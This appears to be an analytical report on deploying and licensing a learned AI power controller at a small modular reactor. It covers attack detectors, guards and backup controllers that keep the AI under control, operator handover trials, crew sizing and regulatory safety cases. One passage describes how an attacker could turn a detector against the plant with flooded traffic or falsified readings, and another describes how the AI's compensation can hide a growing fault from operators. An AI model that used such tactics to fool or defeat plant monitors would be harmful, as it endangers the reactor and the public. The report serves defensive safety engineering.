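To limit false alarms to one a month, the detector's false-alarm rate must be about 0.0023 per cent per check. Even then, about twelve alarms in thirteen would be false if there were one real attack a year, which is a pessimistic assumption. With one attack in 20 years, 240 of every 241 alarms would be false.

The PUR-1 detector raised no false alarms in 37,560 checks of normal plant readings, but the checks were one second apart and covered only about ten hours. To claim fewer than one false alarm a month with 99 per cent confidence, the developer would need about 4.6 months without a false alarm. Running the detector in shadow mode can provide that evidence, as long as the trial includes startups, maintenance and changes in grid demand.

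Chatzidakis and colleagues assume that a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm. This is reasonable for a single alarm, but not if frequent false alarms lead the crew to dismiss a real one.

Requiring two independent detectors to agree greatly reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Suppose one detector monitors network traffic and another monitors plant physics, each checking once a minute with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. If their errors are independent, both raise a false alarm together once in a million checks, or about once every two years. If each independently detects 90 per cent of attacks, both detect 81 per cent. With one attack a year, about six in ten joint alarms are then true.

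Most of the gain disappears if the two detectors' false alarms share a cause. Restarting a network switch during maintenance, for example, could produce odd traffic and interrupt the plant readings at the same time. If shared causes make the network detector raise a false alarm along with 5 per cent of the physics detector's false alarms, the crew gets about 26 false joint alarms a year, and only 3 per cent of joint alarms are true. Requiring an alarm in several successive checks has the same weakness. It removes false alarms caused by brief noise, but a badly calibrated sensor can trigger one at every check.

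A rule that requires both signs also misses attacks that produce only one. For example, an attacker who falsifies a reading without flooding the network would not set off the traffic detector. The plant can avoid this by having staff check a single sign during the shift and call the security team immediately if both appear.

### What the detector may do on its own

The least risky choice is a detector that only informs the crew. A false alarm then wastes their time, and they can check the suspect reading against other instruments before they act. But the response may come too late if the attack moves quickly or the crew is busy.

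The detector could also isolate part of the plant's network, for example by cutting the remote link or handing control of the AI's rod to the backup controller. If someone needs two hours to investigate and reconnect after each false alarm, 526 false alarms a year would keep the AI out of use for 12 per cent of the year, while 12 would keep it out of use for a total of one day.

An automatic trip is much more expensive. Twelve false trips a year would cost the example plant about $2.3 million in lost output if each shut it down for a day. The plant would also trip about 25 times as often as it does under conventional control.

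An attacker could also exploit any automatic response. Someone who cannot reach the protection system could make the detector shut down the reactor by flooding the network it monitors or feeding it a reading that looks falsified. Twelve plants with the same detector might all trip together. Chatzidakis and colleagues warn that altered data could make an AI misjudge the plant's state and lead to inappropriate responses, with potentially catastrophic results. An attacker could also provoke harmless isolations for weeks, until the crew switches the function off.

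The detector's location limits what it can safely do. The Purdue models ran on a computer outside the reactor's control network, which suits a detector that only informs people. To trip the reactor, a detector there would need a connection back into the protection system, and that connection would undo the one-way link that keeps intruders out.

At the example plant, the detector could reasonably cut the remote link and hand over control of the AI's rod, because the plant can run safely without either. A person should approve reconnection. The detector should not trip the reactor, since the protection system already does that. If the crew no longer trust their readings, they can still trip the reactor by hand and rely on passive cooling.

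That choice would not suit every reactor. If a plant needs powered pumps after shutdown, a trip during an attack on the grid could leave it dependent on backup generators, which the attacker may also have compromised. If a reactor is already shut down for refuelling, a trip achieves nothing, and isolating the wrong network could stop the controller that runs the cooling pumps. The developer therefore has to identify the safe state for each operating condition before allowing the detector to trigger any action.

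## Preparing operators to supervise AI and take over from it

The crew of the example plant investigates alarms, decides when the AI may resume control of its rod, and can trip the reactor by hand if the automatic trip fails. A developer who counts people as a safeguard needs evidence that they will notice the AI's error, have enough time and information to act, and still have the skill to do it.

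Suppose operators notice nine in ten errors, have enough time to respond in nine in ten of those cases, and then act correctly nine times in ten. They would prevent harm from about 73 per cent of errors. In practice, these probabilities would not be independent, because an operator who notices an error late has less time and is more likely to make a mistake.

### Why supervision is difficult

In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, NRC human factors psychologists Morrow and Hughes Green (2026) expect operators of advanced reactors to do little by hand and to depend on displays for signs of trouble. They warn that situational awareness, an operator's grasp of what the plant is doing and will do next, can decline when operators rarely intervene and then have to re-engage quickly.

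Skills fade for the same reason. If the AI at the example plant hands back control once every 30 days and ten operators share the shifts, each operator takes over from it about once a year. If the developer improves the AI so that it hands back control only once every 300 days, each operator waits about eight years between handovers. Operators therefore need more simulator training as the AI improves. Bye asks whether people who have only monitored a plant will be able to intervene at all.

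The AI can also compensate for a fault and so hide it from the operators who are supposed to notice it. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists this among the ways automation can fail even when every part of it works as designed. At the example plant, a faulty valve might slowly cool the water entering the core, which adds reactivity. The AI would push its rod in step by step, and power would stay on target. When the rod reached the end of its permitted range, the guard would hand control of it to the backup controller, and the crew would discover a fault that had been growing for hours. A display comparing the rod's position with its usual position at that power would reveal the problem much earlier.

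Over-reliance is a separate problem, because operators may see the evidence of an error and still follow the AI. Bye distinguishes trustworthiness, a property of the system, from trust, an attitude of the user. Users can trust a system that is wrong or distrust one that is right. The best figures come from a healthcare experiment, described in Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, in which people used AI predictions to judge whether patients were heading for an emergency. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 per cent. The most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100 per cent, even when the accompanying explanatory data did not support the predictions.

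That result is a reason not to rely on explanations to correct bad advice. Bye expects little from attempts to show users an AI's inner workings, but thinks it may be possible to explain the reasons for its conclusions. For the power controller, a useful handover message would give the condition that caused the handover, the rod's recent movements and the time left before power reaches a limit. A ranking of the network's most influential inputs would take longer to read and not help the operator decide what to do.

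Bye also suggests, as "a wild idea", mixing good and bad advice at random so that operators have to stay alert. Deliberately bad advice would be hard to justify in a running plant, but instructors could use it in a training simulator.

### Safe handover as the test for high automation

Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues at the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald argue in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (2025) that the essential test for high automation is whether AI and people can hand control to each other at acceptable risk. They assume that a person will continue to either share control of the reactor or supervise it, in which case control will sometimes have to change hands. Reactor processes leave little room for a late or incomplete transfer.

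One example is a 2010 event at the US plant Arkansas Nuclear One. Operators did not properly finish switching a control rod from automatic to manual control, and power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds. The AI power controller makes only four selections in that time.

Mascherona and colleagues used System-Theoretic Process Analysis to list unsafe transfers of control. A person may take over without understanding the state of the plant, or may miss the signs that a takeover is necessary. The machine may signal for help too late. A person may also hand control to the machine while a fault persists. In the example plant, returning control to the AI poses another hazard. The AI needs a record of the past day's power to allow for xenon. If its data link was down while the crew had control, it will restart with a gap in that record and may move the rod the wrong way.

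They do not propose a numerical score for handover risk. They define risk as uncertainty in controlling a hazard and follow the UK principle that the owner must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which does not require a number. The developer would:

1. find the causes of unsafe transfers and address them
2. apply established good practice
3. add safety margins and further layers of protection for causes that nobody has found
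4. calculate the risk with a PRA, if required.

This is a sound order of work, but an assessor could not use it to compare two designs. Mascherona and colleagues also assume that the AI itself is suitable and have not yet applied the method to a real plant. They suggest automated reactor startup as a first case.

A developer can supply a number by treating failed handovers as a source of demands on the protection system. With one handover every 30 days, the example plant has about 12 a year. If the crew mishandles one in 50 (an invented figure) and each failure leads to a demand, handovers add about 0.24 demands a year, about half the 0.5 a year assumed for conventional control.

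### What simulator experiments show

The most relevant nuclear experiment took place at Halden in Norway in 2022 and 2023. Arigi and Eitrheim tested 20 licensed operators from the US and Sweden on a simulator of six water-cooled SMRs. None had run several reactors at once. Four crews of two and four crews of three worked through scenarios of 10 to 20 minutes with growing numbers of planned tasks and faults.

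When the researchers made one reactor's power rise abnormally, every three-person crew saw it on the overview screen within seconds, but the two-person crews missed it for at least a few minutes. The larger crews could usually spare someone to watch all six units, while the smaller ones depended more on alarms. As scenarios became harder, the two-person crews also stopped having a colleague check every action. Yet both groups rated their workload similarly, so a developer relying only on those ratings would have missed the difference.

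Part of the gap may come from training, since the first two crews had only classroom instruction. Those crews also appear to have had two people each. Every crew faced the scenarios in the same order, and the experiment did not include a learned controller.

A developer has to test the intended crew in the intended control room, because older experiments do not give a simple rule about crew size. Researchers compared crews at a conventional plant with crews at a simulated plant with passive safety systems (NRC, 2000). In Arigi and Eitrheim's summary, four people outperformed three at the conventional plant, but two outperformed four at the passive one, although the smaller crews had a higher workload. The original researchers attributed the reversal to the design of the control rooms. In a 2010 Halden experiment, three-person crews performed tasks worse with two reactors than with one, but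 had better situational awareness.

Newer studies address more specific weaknesses. A meeting programme from IFE (2024) lists a Korean simulator experiment on human reliability in multi-unit control rooms and a second Halden experiment on automation failure. The draft programme for IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2026* (2025) adds studies of the loss of overview displays and of typical errors in multi-unit SMR operation. Both programmes give the studies' titles but not their results.

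### What Part 53 allows

The older US rule sets minimum crews in a table. The table covers at most two reactors run from one control room, so one running twelve would need an exemption, according to *Control Room Staffing for Small Reactors* by the trade association NEI. Under the newer, optional Part 53, the applicant proposes the minimum number of licensed operators, their positions and their qualifications. The NRC then reviews the analysis behind the proposal, which must cover every mode of operation. According to eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements*, the owner must keep to the approved staffing plan until the fuel has permanently left the reactor.

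Part 53 defines a *self-reliant-mitigation facility* as a plant that can meet the safety criteria for accidents without human action. It classes every other plant as an *interaction-dependent-mitigation facility*. Self-reliant plants can use *generally licensed reactor operators* instead of operators individually licensed by the NRC.

The example plant might qualify as self-reliant because its protection system and passive cooling work without the crew. But if its accident analysis takes credit for a manual trip, the developer cannot claim that the plant needs no human action. Even a self-reliant plant may depend on its crew to catch AI errors that develop slowly, and the classification does not show that the crew can do that.

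The example plant also needs permission to change its output automatically in response to outside signals, which is its main job. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that the older rules do not allow this. Part 53 allows it if the owner has measures to stop demands for output from compromising safe operation.

For remote operation, the regulations in the eCFR require that licensed operators be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are. A remote control centre therefore needs a trip command, even though this creates a security risk. The developer must also submit a concept of operations that sets out the roles of people and automation in normal and abnormal conditions.

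Supporters of the new approach argue that staffing should reflect what a plant needs from people. In *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, the law firm Perkins Coie expects smaller crews and general licences to reduce operating costs meaningfully at some designs, particularly SMRs and microreactors in remote places. The older staffing table could force an owner to pay for operators who have almost nothing to do, and bored operators are less vigilant.

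HFES, the US professional society for human factors specialists, supported the proposed Part 53 but wanted the NRC to keep its existing human factors rules as a minimum, including the individual licensing rules that general licences replace at self-reliant plants. A staffing analysis also needs evidence about how crews perform, and very little exists for SMRs. The NRC finalized the rule in March 2026, and NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) dates its reports on the human factors of remote and autonomous operation to April and May. Early applicants will have to produce much of the evidence themselves, with no earlier approvals to follow.

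### One crew and twelve units

Suppose a company builds twelve copies of the example plant and supervises them from one centre with three operators on shift. Each AI hands back control once every 30 days, so the centre receives a handover every 2.5 days on average, or 146 a year. If each handover takes one operator 10 minutes, they take about 24 hours a year in total. If they occur independently, two overlap only once every two or three years. On these figures, three operators look like more than enough.

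But a grid disturbance can push all twelve AIs outside their permitted range at once. The average of one handover every 2.5 days doesn't show whether handovers coincide, because it would be the same if twelve of the year's 146 handovers came together.

Assume for now that the plants have no backup controllers, and that a unit trips unless an operator starts work on it within 15 minutes:

| Crew | Last unit gets attention after | Units reached in time |
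|---|---|---|
| Three operators, each working alone | 30 minutes | 6 |
| Two working as a pair to check each other, one monitoring | 110 minutes | 2 |
| Six operators, each working alone | 10 minutes | 12 |

With three operators working alone, six units trip and the grid loses 600 megawatts when it is already in trouble. If the operators still check each other's actions, ten units trip. Six operators could reach every unit, but only without those checks. The company would also have to pay three extra people on every shift for an event that might happen once a year.

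Experience at existing plants suggests that companies may end up adding those people. IFE (2013) found that multi-unit control rooms typically had two operators per unit in normal operation, and could have between one and three per unit if all units lost the grid. The twelve-unit centre would have a quarter of an operator per unit. IFE also reported that plants gradually lost their initial staffing savings, partly because of the risk of multi-unit disturbances. Up to 37 people had crowded into a control area designed for 6 to 10.

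It is better to give the crew more time. If each plant's backup controller can hold the reactor steady for two hours, three operators can attend to all twelve units and still check each other's work. The backup should take over as soon as the plant detects the disturbance, before the AI reaches unfamiliar conditions. The crew should see one grouped alarm and a list of units, with the one closest to a limit first. Arigi and Eitrheim found that crews disliked handling several failures at once and needed clear priorities. Afterwards, an operator should return the units to AI control one at a time.

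Twelve identical backup controllers could share a software fault. If they all failed, the protection systems would have to trip the reactors and passive cooling would have to work without help from the crew. Even if both worked, the company would lose 1,200 megawatts. It should therefore test the backup controllers against recorded grid disturbances before it decides on a crew of three.

### What a handover trial should measure

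The trial should use the crews who will run the centre, on a simulator with the real displays and the frozen version of the AI. Participants in a trial expect something to go wrong, so instructors should place some AI errors late in long, uneventful shifts. The errors should include some that the AI flags, some that it does not, and wrong advice with a convincing explanation. Instructors should also test all twelve handovers at once.

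The trial also needs crews who work without the AI. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), an experiment with a simulated formaldehyde plant, is a useful model. It divided 92 participants into four equal groups with different levels of support, and only one group had AI advice. This design can separate the effect of the AI from that of better alarms or procedures. But most of the participants were students, and a nuclear trial needs qualified operators.

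The developer should fix the failure criteria before the trial starts:

| Measure | Result that fails the trial |
|---|---|
| Time from the AI's error to the end of the crew's response | Longer than the plant can safely wait |
| Control of the rod | At any moment, nobody has control or two parties both believe they have it |
| Choice of unit | A crew moves a rod at the wrong reactor |
| Response to wrong advice | Crews with the AI do worse than crews without it |
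| Return of control | A crew gives the rod back to the AI while the fault persists |
| Condition of the plant | Any unit exceeds a limit assumed in the accident calculations |

Average times can hide a failure here too, so the slowest crew should decide the first result.

Even a trial without failures supports only a modest claim. If eight crews, the number in the Halden experiment, each handle one twelve-unit handover correctly, the developer can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that crews fail less than 31 per cent of the time. To claim less than 10 per cent with the same confidence, 29 different crews would all have to succeed, because repeated runs with the same crew are not independent. Few companies will have that many crews. If the PRA assumes that operators fail in only 1 per cent of handovers, an assessor should ask what other evidence supports that figure. If there is none,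 the developer should change the plant so that it can tolerate a missed handover.

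## Making the safety case to the regulator

A handover trial, a guard test and a failure-rate estimate each support one part of the case for the AI power controller. The developer has to combine them into a *safety case*, a documented, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. A regulator then has to accept it. The US, the UK and Canada have no AI-specific reactor rules, so the developer must also work out which general rules apply and how a learned controller could meet them.

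### Finding the rules that apply

Nuclear rules mostly depend on what a piece of equipment does for safety, whatever technology is inside it. A developer who searches the regulations for "artificial intelligence" will find very little and might wrongly conclude that very little applies. It is better to search function by function:

1. Choose the country and the licensing route.
2. Write down what the plant relies on each item for, including the AI, the guard and the backup controller.
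3. Find the requirements for each of those functions.
4. Mark every requirement that assumes a person does the task, that a calculation is based on physics, or that a reviewer can trace the code to a specification.
5. Discuss the marked requirements with the regulator before applying.

The last step saves both sides time. Dennis, a data scientist at the NRC, notes in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (2025) that without guidance, neither the applicant nor the reviewer can easily tell whether an application is complete. Dennis adds that early meetings and draft reports have helped.

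Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, the US NRC is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that both terms refer to the same technologies, so a search of the agency's website should include both.

### The US gap assessment and Part 53

In June 2023, the NRC began to check whether its regulations and guidance leave room for AI. Its contractor, the Southwest Research Institute, examined more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations. For each guide, the institute asked whether AI could serve within its scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow that, and whether it would help a reviewer evaluate the result. The assessment, published in October 2024, found possible gaps in 71 guides, about one in seven. Nuclear Engineering International describes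 the eight categories, which the table applies to the example plant:

| Category of gap | Example |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | A guide assumes that an operator moves the rod |
| Special computations | A network forecasts fuel temperatures, and no guide explains how to evaluate it |
| Testing before and during startup | The list of systems to test omits the AI controller |
| Habitable control rooms | The guide protects the air for operators who may be hundreds of kilometres away |
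| Periodic testing and monitoring | A pump-fault predictor replaces a technician's check |
| Software for safety-related uses | Existing guides apply to an AI trip function but may need additions |
| Radiation safety support | A language model drafts a report that only a certified professional may write |
| Training and human factors | Nobody has settled whether crews must practise tasks that the AI normally does |

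Periodic testing and monitoring is the most common subject of the guides that conflict with AI use. The regulations have fewer conflicts, because most require only that someone or something complete an action. The two exceptions are calculations of how the emergency cooling system would perform and how easily the reactor's steel could fracture. The regulations call for physics-based models in both, so a developer could not simply substitute a neural network. NRC calls the framework "generally sufficient" to accommodate AI, though some areas may need more guidance.

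Part 53 is the first new US framework for licensing reactors since 1989, according to NRC (2026). The older Part 50 was designed around water-cooled reactors, so developers of other designs have had to seek exemptions. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that officials at the NRC, which wrote the rule, expect to approve designs under Part 53 within 18 months and think applications could cost half as much or less.

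Applicants under Part 53 use risk analysis to sort equipment into three classes. The text in eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) gives the definitions, and the last column shows how the example plant's developer might apply them:

| Class | Meaning | At the example plant |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | The plant relies on it to meet the safety criteria for design-basis accidents | Protection system |
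| Non-safety-related but safety-significant | Provides needed defence in depth or performs a function that matters to risk | Guard and backup controller |
| Non-safety-significant | Neither of these | AI power controller, if the safety analysis assumes nothing about its behaviour |

The safety analysis must still cover an AI in the lowest class. Under Part 53, an *anticipated event sequence* is one that the owner expects at least once in the plant's life. If the AI brings demands on the protection system to two a year, the plant will experience about 120 in 60 years, so the developer has to analyse them as anticipated event sequences, whatever the controller's class. The developer must also state how each safety function is divided between people, automation, and active, passive or inherent features of the plant. A reviewer can use that statement to check whether the plant relies on an AI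 that its developer has classed as unimportant.

### The UK, Canada and international standards

UK law sets goals and leaves the method largely to the owner, who must show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. ONR's guidance for software important to safety relies on two kinds of evidence. *Production excellence* means that the developer followed good standards from specification to commissioning. *Independent confidence-building measures* are checks of the finished system, such as code analysis or statistical testing, by people who did not build it.

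The guard could satisfy both, because it is short and has a written specification. The AI controller would have trouble meeting production excellence, because no reviewer can trace a network's parameters to individual requirements. The developer could strengthen the independent checks by having another team test the controller on its own simulator and prove limits on the network's outputs. ONR would still expect the developer to identify weaknesses in the production process and compensate for them. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports that a 2021 Adelard study found ONR's safety principles strong but concluded that its detailed guidance needed interpretation for machine learning.

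In Canada, a developer would start from the CNSC's REGDOC-2.5.2, on reactor design, and the national standard CSA N290.14, on qualifying digital equipment. REGDOC-2.5.2 lets an applicant propose an alternative to a requirement. This helps a developer whose AI doesn't fit the usual method, but the developer still has to prove that the alternative would be at least as safe.

The IAEA's main document on the subject, *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, is a broad introduction to data, lifecycle management and explainability. According to ONR, the agency was still preparing a second document, on safety and security, in April 2026. Neither kind of publication is binding on a plant.

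Among the International Electrotechnical Commission's nuclear standards, IEC 61513 covers whole control and protection systems, IEC 60880 covers software for the most important safety functions, and IEC 62138 covers software for less important ones. All three assume conventional engineering, in which developers can trace requirements through the design to the tests. The commission has also published IEC TR 63468, a technical report on nuclear uses of AI, but technical reports set no requirements. Outside the nuclear series, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI-based fault correction as not recommended at integrity levels 2 to 4. That entry covers one narrow technique, so it doesn't settle whether a plant may use a guarded AI controller.

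**The EU AI Act** could apply to some reactor controls. Its list of high-risk systems includes AI used as a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity or heating supply, with no exemption for civil nuclear plants. One of the Act's explanatory recitals describes such components as directly protecting infrastructure or people without being necessary for the infrastructure to function. The AI trip function fits that description well. The power controller fits less well because it runs the plant in ordinary operation. However, the Act's main definition also covers components whose failure endangers health or safety. A developer could argue that the guard and the protection system would prevent a controller failure from doing so.

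If the Act applies, the developer will have duties on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Much of the evidence would be the same as for a nuclear safety case, but compliance with the Act would not replace the nuclear licence. A cautious developer would prepare for the high-risk duties in both cases and seek a formal view on the controller.

### Whether the existing rules are enough

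In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, Dennis calls the US regulations "fairly flexible enough" for AI. He adds that verifying properties such as explainability is harder and that few consensus standards exist.

Saunders, the opinion writer who claimed that four reactors already use AI, disagrees with the NRC's approach. In a later column for Fierce Network, he calls it a category error to regulate AI like any other software component, because AI learns, changes and fails differently. He also objects to the Trump administration's proposal to cut the NRC's 2027 budget by about 8 per cent and eliminate nearly 200 posts while the agency oversees 94 reactors and licenses new designs. The administration considers the agency outdated and too risk-averse. Saunders infers that the real aim is to weaken the regulator, but he cites no direct evidence.

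The rule on load following is a concrete test of both positions. The eCFR text of Part 53 allows a plant to follow load if at least one of several listed means can immediately refuse demands for output. If the grid operator asks the example plant for 40 per cent power, below its permitted minimum of 50 per cent, the guard rejects the request. The existing rule works for this design because a reviewer can send the same request on a test rig and watch the guard refuse it, without knowing anything about neural networks.

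Suppose the reactor receives a grid request to return to full power when xenon is near its peak. The request is within the permitted range, but following it might require withdrawing the rod further than the accident calculations assume. If the developer claims that the AI will detect and reject such requests, the reviewer needs evidence that it will do so after any recent pattern of operation. The rule specifies the required result but no test method, data standard or acceptable error rate for a learned component. Saunders has a point about this gap, but his argument that AI changes differently is weaker for this controller because engineers froze its parameters before installation.

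The developer can avoid the difficulty by having the guard block any request that would move the rod outside its range. A more ambitious design would leave the question to NRC reviewers, and a smaller agency that aims to finish its review within 18 months may have fewer people with the time and knowledge to judge it.

Dennis reports that the NRC's working group considered nine options for AI guidance and ranked "no change" and "new rulemaking" among the least desirable. It preferred a range of guidance documents, each suited to a particular use. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria*, a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, also favours guidance over new regulations, to avoid adding uncertainty. Guidance seems the right choice for now, because nobody knows enough about assuring learned controllers to write detailed rules for them. But applicants can't use guidance until it is written.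 The gap assessment's main recommendations, on data quality, rare events, fail-safe design and learned computations, describe most of what the second case lacks.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is commonly organised into claims, arguments and evidence. A *claim* is a statement that could be true or false. The *evidence* is the set of facts, such as test records and measurements. The *argument* explains why those facts support the claim.

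For example, a safety case may claim that the guard blocks any rod step that could take power past 105 per cent within ten seconds. The evidence is a record of tests in which the guard received every possible proposal at readings on both sides of each limit, and made the right decision every time. The argument is that these tests cover every kind of decision the guard makes, because it handles only three proposals and a few measurements. The argument also assumes that each rod step adds no more reactivity than engineers measured during commissioning. If a step adds more, the claim could be false even though the guard passed every test.

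An assessor should examine the argument most closely. For each piece of evidence, the assessor can ask the developer what could make the claim false even if the evidence is accurate. If the developer has no answer, the safety case probably contains an unstated assumption.

ONR used three main claims in its recent work with industry: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them initially, and it will meet them in future. For the example plant, they would support the overall claim that the plant is safe enough while the AI power controller moves one rod to follow the grid between 50 and 100 per cent power. The claim tree could look like this:

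| Claim | Evidence | What could still make it false |
|---|---|---|
| **1. The requirements are sufficiently defined** | | |
| 1.1 The limits cover the harm that the rod can do | Hazard analysis and simulated worst sequences of movements | A hazard that nobody listed |
| 1.2 The limits suit this core | Measurements of the rod's effect during commissioning | Changes as the fuel ages |
| **2. The system meets the requirements initially** | | |
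| 2.1 The guard stops any proposal that breaks a limit | Tests on both sides of every limit | A rod stronger than measured |
| 2.2 The protection system trips the reactor if the guard fails | 46,050 simulated demands without a failure | Demands unlike those in the tests |
| 2.3 No single fault or attack defeats the AI, guard and protection system together | Traced inputs, power supplies and calibration tools, and attack tests | A link that nobody traced |
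| 2.4 Total demands average at most about 2.5 a year | A rule that switches off the AI after it causes two in a year | A crew that misjudges the cause of a demand |
| 2.5 The crew can take over when necessary | Handover trial | Too few crews to support a strong claim |
| **2.6 The AI does no serious harm within the guard's limits (weakest branch)** | Simulated fuel cycles and shadow mode | Slow errors that neither test can show |
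| **3. The system will meet the requirements in future** | Monitoring and change-control plan | An unnoticed change in the AI or plant |

Claims 2.1 to 2.4 require no knowledge of how the network makes its selections or how often it errs. Claim 2.6 does require such knowledge, because neither the guard nor the protection system checks for slow errors, such as a rod left slightly too deep every night.

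The evidence for claim 2.6 comes mostly from a simulator of a core that has never run. Shadow mode cannot supply the missing evidence, because slow errors caused by the AI's own actions do not develop when it is not in control. Even after the AI takes over, an error that appears on one night in 100 has only a 60 per cent chance of occurring at least once in 90 nights, and someone would still have to notice it.

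The developer can repair this branch by claiming less. For the first load of fuel, the AI might operate only between 80 and 100 per cent power, with a fixed limit on the hours its rod spends at each depth. The guard can enforce both limits, which moves part of claim 2.6 into claim 2.1. Detectors inside the core can then show whether heat is distributed as the simulator predicted. This loses some of the AI's benefit, but it follows a recommendation in ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) to introduce AI in phases. ONR also advises strict controls at first, which owners can relax as operating experience justifies.

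### RegLab's mock safety case

Regulators have practised assessing an AI system less demanding than a power controller. They did so through RegLab, a project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) that brings together regulators, plant operators and technology companies. OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* lists participants from Canada, France, Japan, Korea, Spain, the UK and the US. For the first cycle, in late 2025, the participants invented a system that monitors plant data in real time and flags anomalies. They wrote a mock case covering its safety, security, environmental effects and safeguards (measures that keep nuclear material out of weapons), then examined the case in two workshops, as Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes.

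The participants thought such a system could detect problems earlier, improve safety margins and reduce costs. They were most cautious about using its output to justify running a plant closer to its limits. The plant's safety then depends on the system's accuracy. Suppose fuel can safely produce 100 units of heat and the plant normally runs at a reported 90. If the true value is 5 per cent higher than the monitor reports, the fuel produces 94.5 units and remains safe. If the owner relies on the monitor to run at a reported 96, the same error takes the fuel to 100.8, which is over the limit.

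The participants concluded that explainability alone is not enough for uses like this. According to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, they held that an AI system should provide reasons that people can measure and audit, while defence in depth remains the foundation. One option they discussed was checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model. In the example above, a separate heat calculation could reveal the 5 per cent error, but an explanation of which sensors influenced the monitor probably could not.

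Their other main concern was data. A large dataset is not enough if its records are poor or do not represent the conditions in which the AI will operate. Nuclear News reports that they suggested independent verification, records that auditors can trace, and tight limits that keep an AI within the conditions it was trained for. For the example monitor, a reviewer could ask where each training record came from and request a test showing that the monitor stops giving advice when the plant leaves those conditions.

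These findings are experienced people's judgements about a hypothetical system. RegLab did not measure the performance of any real monitor, and according to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project*, the process is neither a regulatory shortcut nor an endorsement of a technology. Developers can use its questions but can't cite the process as acceptance of their product. The report recommends working groups to write guidance on verification, validation and the practical boundaries of AI. Smeatham and Sefta (2025), in *International RegLab Project*, list cyber security and the use of AI in preparing safety cases among the topics for 2026 and 2027.

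### The UK sandbox

The UK has used a similar process, called a *regulatory sandbox*, for uses of AI that owners actually plan. Regulators and companies explore together what evidence a new technology would need before anyone applies for permission. The first pilot, in 2023, covered AI for plant maintenance and for robots working in confined spaces, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*. ONR led a second project with four nuclear companies and several other regulators from September 2025 to March 2026.

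For each use, the participants held a two-hour technical workshop online, then a half-day session to refine the problem and draft an assurance case. They then met in person for a full day to work on the hardest parts of the case, including how to check the AI after changes and how people would work with it. They compared each AI with conventional methods, since UK owners have to justify the option they choose.

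ONR describes three tasks:

| Task | Performance | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Find defects in X-ray images of welds | Target: detect 90% of serious defects, with 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews flagged images and samples the rest |
| Estimate how runny waste sludge is from video of falling drops | Preliminary target: at least two drops in every three correct | Qualified staff decide how full to make the container |
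| Pick out certain items of radioactive waste | Currently detects about 80% | A separate detector measures the radiation from items the AI picks |

The regulators found no fundamental reason these concepts could not fit within existing rules, but said this was not a formal position and that a separate team would assess any real application. The project tested the arguments more than the software. For example, the company developing the sludge system had not yet built its training dataset, so nobody could know whether the model would reach its target.

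The weld target is specific enough to test. If the AI found all 29 serious defects in a representative test, that would support the claim of 90 per cent detection with 95 per cent confidence. If it missed one, it would need to find 45 of 46. Good factories produce few defects, so even this many may be hard to collect. ONR also states that the team trains and tests its models only on images of defects. Such a test can measure how many defects the AI misses, but not how often it would reject a sound weld.

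A model that only just meets the target would still miss one serious defect in ten. If the radiographer checks a random tenth of the images that the AI cleared, each missed defect has a 10 per cent chance of being in that sample. The safety case therefore has to show that other inspections can catch the remaining defects or that other layers of protection can tolerate them.

The waste-sorting task has a similar weakness. The present manual process combines careful inspection with radiation checks and has sent no items to the wrong waste stream. In the proposed arrangement, as described, the radiation detector would check only the items that the AI identifies, so it could correct a wrong pick but would not catch an item that the AI overlooked. At 80 per cent detection, the AI would overlook one item in five. The developers aim to match the manual record, so they need either a much better model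 or a check on the waste left behind.

For the example plant, these tasks are useful precedents only for the structure of the assurance case. All three use frozen models, each trained on labelled examples to do one thing. ONR notes that such models are easier to validate than those trained by reinforcement learning. The plant's power controller was trained by reinforcement learning, and it acts every ten seconds, whereas a specialist can look at a weld image for as long as necessary.

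### Safety evidence written by AI

Developers can use AI to write the safety case as well as to run the plant. In 2026, the US Department of Energy announced a demonstration in which a tool from the company Everstar generated a 208-page chapter of an NRC licence application in a day. At ten minutes a page, an engineer would need about 35 hours to check the chapter against its sources, so the time saved depends heavily on how carefully people check the draft. The page count does not show whether the chapter was accurate, and the department presented the work as a proof of concept.

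Khlaaf and Guerra object to this use of AI in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report from the AI Now Institute, a US research group often critical of the technology industry. They argue that preparing licensing documents makes engineers reason about hazards, and that using a language model could bypass that reasoning and introduce subtle errors into text that reads well. Developers and laboratories that use such tools reply that the software mainly assembles existing material and that qualified people verify and revise every draft.

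That reply is convincing for a pump description that already exists in a controlled document, but less so for an argument about why two systems cannot fail together, because engineers often discover a shared power supply while writing the argument. The disagreement is therefore about whether people who start from a finished draft still notice what is wrong or missing.

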